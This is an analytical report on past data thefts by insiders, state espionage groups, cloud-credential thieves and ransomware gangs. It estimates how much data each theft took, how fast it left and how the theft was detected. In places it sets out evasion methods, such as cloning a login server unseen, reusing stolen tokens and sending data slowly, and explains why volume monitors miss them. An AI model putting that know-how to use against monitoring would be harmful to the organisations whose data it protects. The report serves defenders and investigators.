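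Martin admitted stealing and keeping government property from the late 1990s until August 2016, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. He had worked at several agencies for at least seven companies. The 2019 announcement describes a "vast quantity" of material but doesn't give its size in bytes, so the 50 TB is best treated as the amount seized rather than the amount stolen.

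Monitoring drives could not have detected everything Martin took. VOA, the US international broadcaster, reported that the material included a Top Secret email chain that someone appeared to have printed from an official account. The classified documents dated from 1996 to 2016, so Martin was still taking them well after the Manning and Snowden leaks had given agencies a reason to look for insiders removing classified material.

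Martin's own behaviour seems to have exposed him. According to Fortune (2019), citing Politico, someone using the name HAL999999999 sent cryptic Twitter messages to researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky and asked to meet its chief executive. The researchers identified the sender as Martin and tipped off the NSA, and the FBI used the messages to get a search warrant. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, had assumed that tighter scrutiny had caught Martin, but concluded instead that "he got caught because he was an idiot". DW's *Ex-NSA contractor jailed over stolen data* (2019) reported that the judge found no evidence that Martin meant to pass the material on.

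### The CIA's range for Vault 7

The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) concluded that a CIA employee stole between 180 GB and 34 TB of data in spring 2016 from a network on which the agency developed hacking tools. The task force said it could not determine the scope of the theft because the agency did not monitor what users did on the network.

If the CIA had logged reads from its servers or writes to portable drives, investigators could have added up the entries, much as Equifax reconstructed its attackers' commands. Without such logs, they could only set a minimum and a maximum. The minimum probably came from the material WikiLeaks appeared to hold, and the maximum from everything the employee could have reached. This is a guess, because the CIA blacked out much of the reasoning, but a range that wide makes more sense as a pair of limits than as a spread around a best estimate.

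The top of the range, 34 TB, looks unlikely. The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks didn't have the network's "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of all the tools. The folder was better protected than the rest, and WikiLeaks had published older code even though Gold held newer versions that were easier to exploit. Gold was also several terabytes in size, which "made it harder to export", and 34 TB would have been much harder. The employee could have taken files that never reached WikiLeaks, but at 100 megabytes a second, a reasonable speed for a portable hard drive, copying 34 TB takes nearly four days, compared with half an hour for 180 GB.

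The CIA task force equates 180 GB with 11.6 million pages in Microsoft Word, or about 15.5 kilobytes a page. That rate allows a rough estimate of how much data Snowden took, which officials have described by number of documents rather than bytes. A defence intelligence official told the House committee that a printout would make a pile more than three miles high. That is about 48 million sheets at a tenth of a millimetre each, or roughly 750 GB at the task force's rate, which would fit on one portable drive. The estimate is crude, and images could raise it a lot.

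Even with better logs, the CIA's weak safeguards would have hampered an investigation. Users shared administrators' passwords, so login records might not have identified anyone. Controls on removable media were ineffective, which makes a portable drive the most likely means of taking the data, and users could reach old data indefinitely. Yet the network had passed its certification and met every requirement then in force. The CIA monitored users on its main office systems but let the teams that ran specialised systems largely oversee their own security, although earlier leaks at other agencies had shown what was needed.

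The agency learned of the theft about a year later, in March 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. If the thief had given them to a foreign state instead, the task force wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It thought the same was true of the vast majority of data on such systems.

The published pages of the task force's report don't name the employee. TechRadar's *The WikiLeaks breach might just have done the CIA a favor* recounts that the authorities identified Schulte as the suspect in 2018 and that his first jury could not agree on the most serious charges. A second jury convicted him in 2022. The task force recommended splitting up access to the hacking tools and enforcing a strict need to know. In 2020 a US senator was still asking why the CIA didn't follow the government's security advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency's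 Security as "Woefully Lax"*.

### Teixeira's photographs

Teixeira leaked far less data than the others. He maintained computers for an intelligence unit in Massachusetts, which gave him access to a Top Secret network. According to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023), the FBI believed that he started posting classified information by February 2022, at first as paragraphs he had rewritten. Around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents. He reportedly worried about being caught transcribing at work, so he took the documents home. He later pleaded guilty.

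The Washington Times (2023) reported more than 40 images. At 4 MB each, a typical size for a phone photograph, 40 images would fill less than a quarter of one of Manning's CDs, at 160 MB in total. The retyped paragraphs would add almost nothing. Yet the images had Top Secret markings and described a war in progress, including where troops were. Any volume threshold low enough to catch a leak of this size would also be triggered by most ordinary office work.

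Controls on printing might have helped. The unit didn't monitor print jobs and had no rules about what people could print. On nights without an intelligence mission, the only people in the building were a crew of three, who mainly watched over the air conditioning and answered the phones. One of them could be alone for hours. The inspector general found that anyone on that shift could print large amounts without detection.

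In July or August 2022 a colleague saw him reading intelligence that he didn't need for his work, and told his supervisor. On 15 September a colleague saw him copying from the screen onto a sticky note. His superiors told him to shred it, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he did. On 25 October he asked such detailed questions at a briefing that leaders wondered where he had got his information, and they ordered him to stop his "deep dives". On 30 January 2023 he was again seen reading intelligence that he didn't need for his work.

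The unit wrote memos about the last three incidents, but security officials never saw them and received only a much reduced account. The inspector general concluded that three people who understood their duty to report had deliberately not done so, and that unit members had feared security staff might "overreact". The Air Force found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was posting anything. They had seen only that he was reading too much, which is a weaker sign of a leak. Still, a proper report in September would have come about four months before the first photographs, and the inspector general thought reporting could have shortened the leak by several months.

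The images eventually exposed him. He had posted them to a small group, and they then spread much more widely, according to Good Morning America. The FBI arrested him on 13 April 2023, some 14 months after the first posts. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people and relieved the wing's commander. In December, MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023) reported that other units were still doing the intelligence group's work.

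## State espionage campaigns that took data for months or years

An insider can avoid network monitoring by carrying data out on a disc, but hackers working for a foreign intelligence service are usually in another country and have to send what they steal over the internet. They often keep their access afterwards and steal more, sometimes for years.

### How investigators measure a long theft

Mandiant's *APT1*, published in 2013, describes an espionage group that the company had seen inside 141 organisations in 20 industries since 2006. Mandiant named the group APT1 and concluded that it was Unit 61398 of China's People's Liberation Army, based in Shanghai. A month before publication, China's defence ministry had said it was "unprofessional and groundless" to accuse the military of hacking without conclusive evidence.

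Mandiant often couldn't tell how much APT1 had taken. The group packed files into password-protected archives, sent them out and then deleted the archives. An investigator who arrives soon afterwards may find traces, but ordinary use of the machine usually overwrites them. Victims' existing network monitoring rarely recorded or identified the theft. Some victims also cared more about securing their networks again than about finding out what they had lost.

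Investigators can also get evidence from the computers that thieves route their traffic through, as the Equifax attackers allegedly did. Mandiant calls these "hop points", and most are machines that the thieves have broken into elsewhere. An investigator who can watch or seize a hop point sees the operation from the thieves' side. Over two years, Mandiant confirmed 1,905 logins by APT1 to its hop points from 832 IP addresses, 817 of them Chinese. This evidence is better for identifying a group than for measuring how much data it took.

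Prosecutors can also get a court order for the thieves' email, which was central to the case against Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman with residency in Canada. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he conspired with two people in China from about October 2008 to May 2014 to steal military data from American companies. Prosecutors described the two as military officers. Their targets included Boeing's files on the C-17, a military transport plane.

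The figures for the C-17 theft in the emails came from the hackers themselves. The Register's *FBI* (2014) reported a claim of 630,000 files, totaling 65 GB. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016), prosecutors cited a claim by one of the hackers of 85,000 files. A news item reposted on a blog, *A Chinese man has been indicted for allegedly* (2014), gives 85 GB, which may be a mix-up of 65 GB and 85,000 files. If the total was 65 GB, the files averaged about 100 kilobytes at the higher count and 765 kilobytes at the lower one. Both averages are believable for technical documents, so they don't help to choose between the counts.

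An FBI agent checked part of the story by comparing a long listing of C-17 folders, which the conspirators had emailed each other in January 2010, with the folders on Boeing's systems. The two matched in detail. This is good evidence that the conspirators had got into those folders, but it doesn't prove that they copied 65 GB from them. Su admitted that the group stole data, but the facts he agreed to in his plea don't include a volume. Prosecutors couldn't say whose computers some of the stolen files on other aircraft came from, because several contractors had worked on the same projects.

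### How slow the averages are

The largest theft that Mandiant observed by APT1 was 6.5 TB of compressed data from a single organisation over ten months. Ten months is about 26.3 million seconds, so the average rate was:

6,500 GB × 8,000 ÷ 26,300,000 seconds ≈ 2 Mbit/s

Stealing about 21 GB a day would take up 2% of a 100 Mbit/s office line, and a company with terabytes of files worth stealing may well have a faster one. Backups to another site or a few people sending large design files could change the daily total by more than that, so an alarm set low enough to catch an extra 2 Mbit/s would probably go off constantly.

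The thieves may have sent the data in bursts, though, as the Medibank thief seems to have done. Mandiant says that APT1 was not active in its victims' networks every day. If it had sent the 6.5 TB on only one day a week, it would have moved about 150 GB on each of those days, at an average of 14 Mbit/s. A monitor that compared each day's traffic with the previous day's would have been much more likely to detect these bursts.

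APT1 also split large archives into parts. A script that Mandiant recovered made each part 200 MB. At that size, 6.5 TB would fill 32,500 parts, or a little over 100 a day.

Mandiant's total for all 141 victims is much less certain than the 6.5 TB. Mandiant writes in its key findings that APT1 stole "hundreds of terabytes", but later says only that the group "likely" did. It inferred the total from the number of victims and the amount APT1 was evidently able to take from one of them. Even a total of 200 TB would mean an average loss of 1.4 TB per victim. That is possible, but the 6.5 TB theft is the largest known and so a poor guide to how much APT1 typically took.

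In early 2018 hackers took 614 GB from a contractor working for the US Navy's undersea warfare centre, according to The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*. The files concerned Sea Dragon, a secret project to adapt an existing weapon for a new use. The hackers also took signals and sensor data, information on submarine radio rooms and an electronic warfare library. The article doesn't make clear whether the 614 GB covers everything or only Sea Dragon. It relies on unnamed American officials, who blamed China's Ministry of State Security. Investigators may well have measured the volume, since the figure is so specific, but nobody has published how.

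The officials dated the breaches to January and February. If the hackers took the 614 GB steadily over both months, the average rate was about 1 Mbit/s, half that of APT1's largest theft. If they took it all in one weekend, the average was 28 Mbit/s.

The Bulgarian case has the slowest average download rate. In November 2026, Bulgaria's minister for digital transformation, Ivan Vassilev, announced that hackers had downloaded more than 130 GB of government documents since 2021 (The Straits Times, *Bulgaria uncovers five-year cyberespionage operation*, 2026). Over five years, this averages about 71 MB a day, or 6.6 kbit/s, which is about an eighth of the speed of an old 56 kbit/s dial-up modem.

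Vassilev said that several international hacking groups were probably involved and that no conclusive evidence linked them to a particular government. The operation looks like espionage because the documents covered almost every area of government work, but a state may not have carried it out. If several groups took files at different times, the five-year average doesn't describe any one group's thefts.

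The minister also gave the amount as 62 million pages. If those pages took up 130 GB, each averaged about 2 kilobytes, roughly a page of bare text. The CIA's task force on the Vault 7 leak assumed 15.5 kilobytes for a page in Microsoft Word, and at that rate 62 million pages would fill almost 1 TB. The 130 GB may be a compressed size, or officials may have used a rule of thumb to estimate the pages from the gigabytes. If the page count is more reliable, the hackers may have taken several times 130 GB.

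| Theft | Volume | Longest likely transfer period | Average rate over that period | Time needed at 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT1's largest | 6.5 TB, observed by Mandiant | 10 months | 2 Mbit/s | 6 days |
| Navy contractor | 614 GB, from unnamed officials | 2 months | 1 Mbit/s | 14 hours |
| C-17 files | 65 GB, claimed by the hackers | About a year | 16 kbit/s | 1.4 hours |
| Bulgarian government | More than 130 GB, from a minister | 5 years | 6.6 kbit/s | 3 hours |

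In an August 2012 email, one of the hackers described a year-long effort to take the C-17 files, according to the reposted news item.

### Staying for a year or more

APT1 kept its access to a victim for 356 days on average. The longest case lasted at least 1,764 days, almost five years. Mandiant based the average on 91 of the 141 victims, leaving out 50 where the group was still active or Mandiant didn't know when it had last been active.

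Leaving out intrusions that were still going on probably made the average too low, since those could only get longer. Lost evidence also lowers the average, because the earliest surviving trace may date from well after the break-in. But a company that finds and removes an intruder in the first week has little reason to hire Mandiant, so short intrusions are probably missing from the sample, which would make the average too high. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

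The 141 victims are only those that one American firm, Mandiant, could see, largely through its work for companies that had been hacked. Of these, 115 were in the United States. This may be because APT1 preferred English-speaking targets, as Mandiant thinks, but a firm with mostly American clients would find mostly American victims anyway. Mandiant also saw more new victims each year, and warned that this might only reflect its own growth.

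Chinese groups have continued to run long campaigns. Salt Typhoon, a group that US officials link to China, broke into American telephone companies in a campaign that became public in 2024. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at Mandiant and its parent company, Google, reports that the intruders in the BRICKSTORM campaign went undetected for 393 days on average. It attributes the campaign to a set of groups with suspected links to China.

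The averages of 393 days for BRICKSTORM in 2025 and 356 days in 2013 cover different groups and different victims, and only the BRICKSTORM figure is specifically the time before detection. The increase is therefore not evidence that spies have become harder to find. Some of the BRICKSTORM intrusions also probably began earlier than recorded, because many victims' logs had expired.

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder send commands to a machine remotely. The intruders put it on appliances, such as remote-access devices and the systems that run virtual machines. Such appliances often can't run ordinary security software, and many organisations don't have a full list of the ones they own. From an appliance, an intruder can reach the rest of the network and steal data with little monitoring in place to detect it.

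In one example, the intruders used an administrator's account to clone a virtual machine that controlled logins for the network. The clone was ready in under five minutes, and they deleted it less than half an hour after starting. They never switched it on, so any security software installed on it never ran. A copy like this lets a thief extract the network's password database, which is small but very valuable.

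The intruders used valid passwords to log in to the websites where victims' programmers kept source code, and downloaded whole projects as ZIP files. They also read selected people's email by giving an application permission to open any mailbox in Microsoft 365. That email was stored on Microsoft's servers, so copying it probably bypassed the victims' own internet connections.

### How the victims found out

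In the BRICKSTORM cases, several organisations found the malware by scanning their backups, because older ones still contained copies after the intruders had removed it from some live machines. Yoder and colleagues also recommend checking where appliances send traffic. An appliance's management address should contact almost nothing except its manufacturer, for updates and crash reports, so a connection to any other address is suspicious, as the contact with opmsecurity.org was at OPM.

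The hackers inside Bulgaria's government were discovered after a new national monitoring system detected suspicious activity in August 2026. The government hasn't said what the activity was, so the case can't be counted as evidence that measuring outbound volume works. ThreatRoundup's *Spies Spent Five Years Inside Bulgaria's Government, Taking 130 GB* (2026) notes that Bulgaria also hasn't revealed how the hackers got in or what malware they used. Still, the new system found them after existing safeguards had missed them for years, which suggests that they weren't especially well hidden. Equifax similarly discovered its intruders when it renewed its certificate. Vassilev has asked prosecutors to investigate possible failures by state institutions in the years before August.

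The Post doesn't report how the theft from the Navy contractor was discovered. A Navy spokesman pointed to rules that require companies to notify the government of incidents affecting certain sensitive data, but those rules only work if the company notices the intruder. The contractor kept the files on an unclassified network, although officials thought that so much material in one place would count as classified.

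The Secretary of the Navy later asked for an independent review. *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) says the review followed "the loss of significant amounts" of Navy data. According to CyberScoop, the reviewers concluded that the system of relying on contractors to report their own breaches and weaknesses had "demonstrably failed".

Press accounts of the FBI's complaint against Su describe the emails at length but not how the bureau first found them. Canadian police arrested him in June 2014, which was, by the hackers' account, more than four years after they first got into Boeing's network. A US court later sentenced him to 46 months in prison.

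### Why the thieves went slowly

The averages may be low because the thieves deliberately sent data slowly to avoid setting off an alarm, or because they spent most of their time on something other than sending it.

The C-17 case is the best evidence on this, because the thieves discussed their work in writing. One of the hackers emailed Su listings of the files he could reach, and Su marked the ones worth stealing. The hackers dated their first entry into Boeing's network to January 2010, and on 21 January one of them sent Su a batch of C-17 listings. Four days later, Su returned a list with the useful items highlighted in yellow. In one listing of 1,467 pages, he highlighted 146 files and folders.

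Prosecutors thought the purpose of Su's help was to save the hacker from "downloading and examining files that were not needed". They were arguing for a longer sentence, so they had a reason to make his help sound important. But the documents show that he chose files by their technical value, and he had an aviation equipment business and hoped to sell the stolen material.

The hackers also needed time to get through Boeing's defences. In emails quoted in Defense News' *Chinese businessman pleads guilty of spying on F-35 and F-22* (2016), they described 18 domains and about 10,000 machines, and said they found the C-17 data through "painstaking labor and slow groping". The data was on a secret network that stayed disconnected until C-17 staff entered a code. The hackers wanted to be paid, so they may have exaggerated the difficulty. Even so, sending 65 GB at 100 Mbit/s would take less than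 an hour and a half, so the transfer can hardly explain why the job lasted a year.

APT1 seems to have taken its time for a different reason, which was to collect new material as it appeared. In the vast majority of cases, the group kept stealing for as long as it had access. In one case, an intruder returned once a week for four weeks and took only the past week's email. In another, APT1 had access to executives' email for two and a half years while, according to news reports, China was negotiating a large price cut from the same company. Mandiant accepts that the timing may be a coincidence.

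APT1 had a tool that could extract only the emails between two chosen dates. Mandiant suggests that a full archive may be too large to send out quickly, or that the intruder may not want every message. APT1 also split stolen data into 200 MB parts, which Mandiant explains as a way to handle very large files.

The thieves tried not to be caught. Su admitted that his partner used techniques to avoid detection, including while stealing data. The hackers boasted of having "repeatedly skipped around" inside Boeing's network, using many tools and routes. APT1 encrypted much of its traffic and disguised some of it as instant messages or Gmail's calendar. BRICKSTORM's operators installed one sample after the victim had begun investigating them, and set it to wait until a date months ahead before contacting them.

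These precautions hide what the traffic is and where it goes, or protect the intruder's access, but none reduces the amount of data sent. One of the C-17 hackers wrote that they passed stolen files through other countries to avoid "diplomatic and legal complications", in an email quoted by Lemos (2014) in *Chinese National Denied Bail on Charges of Hacking Boeing Network*. They were worried that someone would trace the files to China, which is a separate concern from someone noticing how big the files were.

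So the low averages probably come mostly from time spent searching, choosing files and waiting for new ones. Some of the thieves could also have limited their speed. An investigator could check this only with records of individual transfers, which would show whether the thieves sent data slowly even when the line was free, but Mandiant found that its clients' monitoring had rarely recorded the thefts.

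## Thefts from cloud data platforms

Many organisations now keep their largest databases on space rented from a cloud provider, and their staff log in over the internet to use the data. A thief with a stolen login can do the same from anywhere. The data then travels straight from the provider's data centre to a machine the thief controls, without crossing the victim's own network, so a monitor on the traffic leaving the victim's offices would record nothing, however much the thief took.

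The provider can still measure the traffic, but a large provider has thousands of customers downloading data every day, so a few extra terabytes would hardly change its total. An alarm based on volume would have to measure downloads by customer or account. It would draw on the provider's access log, which can record who requested which data and when. Victims of cloud theft depend on this log much as Equifax depended on the logs of its own servers, except that another company runs the logging system.

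### Capital One's storage buckets

In 2019 Paige Thompson, a former employee of the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), copied data on about 106 million people that the American bank Capital One stored on AWS. The data included information collected from credit card applicants, such as names, addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth and self-reported income (Krebs on Security, 2019).

Thompson got in through a web application firewall, a program that filters out hostile requests to a website, which the bank had misconfigured. Programs on AWS can have their own credentials, which let them fetch stored files without anyone typing a password, and the mistake let Thompson obtain the firewall's credentials. According to BigDATAwire's *Capital One Hack Highlights Poor Data Security Practices* (2019), the Justice Department alleged that she used one command to list the bank's storage folders,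 which AWS calls buckets, and another to copy data from them. The credentials were genuine, so AWS had no obvious reason to refuse her requests.

The Gazette, an Iowa newspaper, reported that prosecutors said she accessed the data at various times between 12 March and 17 July. A file timestamped 21 April in her account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, listed more than 700 folders and buckets.

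On 17 July, someone who had seen Thompson's material emailed Capital One to warn that its data was publicly available on GitHub. The page was easy to trace because its address included her full name, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Thompson Complaint*, and the account also held her CV. Capital One confirmed the intrusion two days later and contacted the FBI.

The tip came 127 days after the first access and 87 days after the date on the file. The bank confirmed the theft within two days, so the evidence was probably already in its logs. But confirming a theft is much easier than spotting one, and the material on GitHub gave the bank a good idea of where to look.

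At 100 to 1,000 bytes per person, the same range assumed for Equifax's records, the data on 106 million people would come to between 11 and 106 GB. On a 100 Mbit/s line, Thompson could have downloaded the smaller amount in 15 minutes and the larger in under two and a half hours.

In August 2019 prosecutors told the court that the Capital One hacker had taken data from what appeared to be more than 30 companies (Fortune, 2019). Krebs on Security inferred from a list she had posted in a chat group that she might have tens of gigabytes of data from other companies. She also used the servers she broke into to mine cryptocurrency, according to *Ex-Amazon cloud worker convicted of massive Capital One hack* (Burnson, 2022). A Seattle jury convicted her in June 2022.

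The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises large American banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2020) accuses the bank of "unsafe or unsound practices". The OCC's announcement (2020) said that the bank had moved much of its technology to the cloud without first setting up an effective way to assess the risks, and had then been slow to correct the problems. According to Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020), the failure dated from 2015, and the bank's own auditors had missed "numerous weaknesses" in how it managed the cloud. A proper assessment would presumably have covered what would replace the monitors on the bank's own network.

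### Old passwords at Snowflake

Snowflake is an American company that stores large databases for other organisations and lets them query the data. In spring 2024 thieves began logging in to its customers' accounts with stolen passwords. Mandiant traced the passwords to infostealers, which are malicious programs that copy saved logins from an infected computer. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reported that the infected computers didn't belong to Snowflake. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks* reported that some of the passwords were several years old and still worked. The thieves needed only a password because the accounts didn't require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone.

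News reports of the case usually mention 165 victims, but the meaning of that number has changed. In 2024 it was the number of organisations warned that they might be exposed, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reported. That October, prosecutors charged Connor Moucka and John Binns with stealing from at least 10 organisations. Moucka, a Canadian, pleaded guilty in August 2026, when prosecutors said that he and others had compromised the data of at least 165 customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Pleads Guilty to Hacking U.S. Cloud Storage Provider*.

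A guilty plea is stronger evidence than a warning, but the department didn't say how much the thieves took from each customer, and for some it may have been very little. The case against Binns, who lives in Turkey, is still unproven. A third man, the American soldier Cameron Wagenius, got 70 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026).

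The U.S. Attorney's Office *Indictment* (2024) gives dates for five of the customers but doesn't name them. The one that lost 50 billion call records is AT&T. The entertainment company is almost certainly Ticketmaster, which Krebs on Security (2026) lists among the victims.

| Victim | Period of access in 2024 | What the thieves took or offered for sale | First ransom approach | Days from first access to approach |
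|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 14 to 28 April | About 50 billion call and text records | 17 May | 33 |
| Entertainment company | 14 April to 18 May | Data on hundreds of millions of customers, as advertised | 24 May | 40 |
| Retailer | 14 April to 24 May | Details of millions of customers | 29 May | 45 |
| European company | 17 April to 8 May | Employees' payroll and identity records | 13 May | 26 |
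| Healthcare company | 24 May to 1 June | Data on over a million customers, as advertised | 11 June | 18 |

Each company must have known of its theft by about the date the thieves first approached it, so if the access dates are right, the last column is an upper limit on the dwell time. All five figures are well below Equifax's 76 days. But they are low largely because the thieves wanted money and had to contact the victims to get it, which a spy with the same passwords would have had no reason to do.

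The dwell times may also be longer. The indictment qualifies its dates with "at least", and by the time of Moucka's plea the Justice Department put the start of the campaign in February 2024, about two months before the earliest activity Mandiant found.

### How the Snowflake thefts came to light

Mandiant's earliest evidence dated from 14 April. Five days later it began investigating data stolen from a database that it couldn't yet identify. By 14 May it had found several Snowflake customers among the victims, and on 22 May Mandiant and Snowflake notified the police.

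This order of events suggests that the campaign was discovered through the stolen data, since an alarm on a customer's account would have identified the database at once. Neither the company nor the prosecutors would have had much reason to mention a bulk-download alarm, so one may still have gone off at one of the 165 customers.

The thieves got into the healthcare company's account two days after the police heard about the campaign. Investigators already knew the thieves' methods, but the thieves could still get into an account until someone changed its password or added a second login factor. Snowflake was at first only "developing a plan to require" a second factor, according to CyberScoop. It now requires one on all accounts, as reported in Krebs on Security's *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions* (2026).

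The indictment also alleges that Moucka and Binns got into Snowflake's own networks between 17 April and 24 May and ran searches in an account that belonged to Snowflake. This doesn't contradict Mandiant's finding that the thieves used customers' passwords to open customers' accounts, but it would mean that Snowflake, which hosted the customers' data, was also a victim.

An alarm on bulk downloads would be harder to set on a platform like Snowflake than on an office network. The NSA's traffic alerts missed Snowden because moving large amounts of data was part of his job. Similarly, companies pay for Snowflake so that their analysts can run queries over billions of rows. A huge query is therefore not very suspicious by itself, but it is much more so when it comes from an internet address that the account has never used before. A provider's log can show both the query's size and the address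 it came from.

The thieves also searched some accounts for valuable data with a program that collected organisation names, users' roles and internet addresses. Prosecutors date these searches to 17 and 19 April at the retailer and 17 April at the entertainment company. An alarm on unusual searches might have alerted those companies weeks before the thieves' access ended, as an alarm on the number of queries might have done at Equifax. Some data might still have been stolen before the alarm went off. Prosecutors say the copying at the retailer may have begun as early as 14 April, three days before the first search they mention there, and the thieves began copying AT&T's records on the first day of known access.

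### Estimating the size of the AT&T theft

Prosecutors say the thieves copied AT&T's records on 14, 15 and 24 April. Few older thefts are dated this precisely. The House Oversight Committee could date most of the OPM thefts only to within a month or two, and Mandiant gives a ten-month period for APT1's largest theft. The AT&T dates probably come from Snowflake's logs, though the indictment doesn't give a source.

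The count of 50 billion calls and texts is also believable. The thieves took records on more than 100 million customers, so the average is no more than about 500 per customer, which many people would reach in a few months.

The indictment doesn't give the size of the 50 billion records in bytes. Each record holds little more than two phone numbers, a time and a duration, which might take up 100 bytes as generously spaced text or 10 bytes after good compression. The total would then be between 500 GB and 5 TB. Downloading that much over three full days would require an average speed of 15 Mbit/s for the smaller amount and 154 Mbit/s for the larger. The higher speed is more than 75 times the average for APT1's largest theft. Prosecutors say the thieves downloaded "terabytes" from all their victims together, which is consistent with either end of the range.

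Even 154 Mbit/s is modest for a data-centre server, and the thieves leased servers from companies all over the world. A victim's office connection limits how fast someone can steal data from the victim's own network, but it did not limit these thefts.

On 27 June a conspirator posted a link to the retailer's stolen data on a criminal forum. According to prosecutors, more than 10 GB of it reached a computer in western Washington state the next day. Somebody there, quite possibly an investigator, had probably followed the link. Prosecutors had a reason to mention the transfer, because it places part of the crime in their district. The 10 GB figure covers only published data, so it is a minimum for the amount stolen.

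The Snowflake case has better dates than most of the older cases and equally good counts of records, but hardly any totals in bytes. Those totals may well exist, because cloud providers often charge customers for moving data out and so have a commercial reason to measure it. AT&T could also have measured the stolen data directly, because the thieves sent it links to copies and it confirmed that the links worked. AT&T paid the ransom the same day in exchange for deletion, but the thieves were demanding more money by August.

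Some cloud services log each file read only if the customer has turned that option on. A customer who hasn't may be unable to determine exactly what was taken, as happened to the CIA after Vault 7.

When there is no official figure, the seller's figure tends to circulate. In 2024 a hacker using the name Satanic offered a 730 GB database from the clothing chain Hot Topic for $20,000, and claimed that the theft stemmed from the Snowflake breach. Nobody has confirmed the connection, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The database reportedly covered about 54 million customers, or some 13.5 kilobytes each, far more than a name, address and phone number take up. Purchase histories could explain the difference, or the seller may have exaggerated the size.

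### Stolen tokens at Salesforce

A second login factor doesn't prevent every theft of this kind. In August 2025 thieves exported data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, a cloud service for keeping records of customers and sales. They used access tokens stolen from Salesloft, whose chat tool, Drift, connects to its customers' Salesforce accounts. A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. An administrator logs in once, using the second factor, to approve the connection. After that, the program can get in with the token alone, and so can anyone who steals it.

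Earlier in 2025, thieves also phoned companies' employees and persuaded them to approve a connection to a program the thieves controlled. The employees themselves issued the token, so the program appeared in the log as properly authorised.

Many connected programs exist to move records in bulk, so an export by one of them probably attracts less attention than an export by a person. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes a continued emphasis on data theft in the second half of 2025 and recommends more automatic defences. An hourly cap on the number of records each connection can export, for example, would limit a theft before anyone had read the log, but it would also delay some legitimate exports.

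### The Azure listings of August 2026

In August 2026 a seller using the name TheHatman was advertising on criminal forums employee records from at least nine large companies. The seller claimed to have downloaded them from the companies' accounts on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, with stolen credentials. The listings ranged from 1.7 million records for McDonald's and 800,000 for Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an Indian technology company, down to 9,000 for Wyndham Hotels, according to TechRadar's *Millions of stolen records allegedly dumped online by mystery "Hatman" hacker*. They totalled about 3.6 million records, and no breach had been confirmed when *3.6M Azure Records Allegedly Stolen From Major Companies* (Abdullahi, 2026) described them on 18 August.

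The samples look genuine. The McDonald's sample has 8,000 rows, and its column names match those in a standard export from Microsoft's employee directory. It also contains garbled characters and cut-off job titles, which are common in real exports and which a forger might not think to add. All the email addresses use domains that McDonald's controls. But the sample has no dates and is less than half a percent of the claimed total of 1.7 million, so SC Media's *McDonald's employee records allegedly stolen from Azure* (2026) treats both the total and the age of the data as unconfirmed.

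Two of the companies said the data was old. Gap said that it was several years old and not sensitive, and that nothing suggested a compromise of its corporate systems. TCS told the stock exchange that it had found no credible evidence of a breach and that the data appeared to be more than four years old, but it didn't confirm the exact age or the source (Gandharv, 2026, *TCS Says Leaked Employee Data 'Appears To Be' Over Four Years Old*).

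TCS added that strong safeguards against the seller's claimed methods had been in place for more than two years. But if the data is over four years old, somebody could have taken it before then. An old theft would also explain why a search for a recent one found nothing.

The security company Hudson Rock calls the data "highly legitimate" on its website, Infostealers, and thinks the logins came from infostealers, as they did at Snowflake. It argues that a flaw in Azure would have exposed many smaller companies too, whereas these victims are nearly all very large. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since a seller would advertise the famous names first. Hudson Rock also specialises in tracking infostealers, so it has a commercial interest in this explanation.

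Even if every record is real, the thefts were small in bytes. A directory entry with a name, job title and contact details might take up a kilobyte, so 3.6 million entries would total about 3.6 GB, which would take about five minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s. An alarm based on download volume would have been unlikely to catch that. A daily limit on how many directory entries one account can read might have worked better, because few employees need to read a million entries.

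## Ransomware attacks that steal data before encrypting it

The thieves who took data from Snowflake's customers could stay hidden for weeks, because copying a database doesn't stop anyone else from using it. But staff notice a ransomware attack as soon as they try to open an encrypted file. In double extortion, a ransomware gang demands money both for the key that unlocks the files and for a promise not to publish its copies. A victim with good backups can manage without the key but can't use them to prevent publication.

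A gang has to copy the data before encrypting it, because a victim that discovers the encryption may well cut its connections. Andrew Witty, then head of UnitedHealth Group, told US senators that the company "immediately severed connectivity" with the data centres of its subsidiary Change Healthcare when a gang encrypted systems there (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024). The gang also has a reason to hurry, since each extra day inside the network gives someone another chance to remove it before it has encrypted anything.

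Extortionists can also be less selective than spies. The hackers in the C-17 case had a businessman mark the files worth stealing, and APT1 stayed in its victims' networks to collect new material as it appeared. Almost any large collection of payroll records and passport scans is enough for a threat to publish, so a gang can copy whole sections of a drive, as Rhysida did at the British Library.

### How fast the data left

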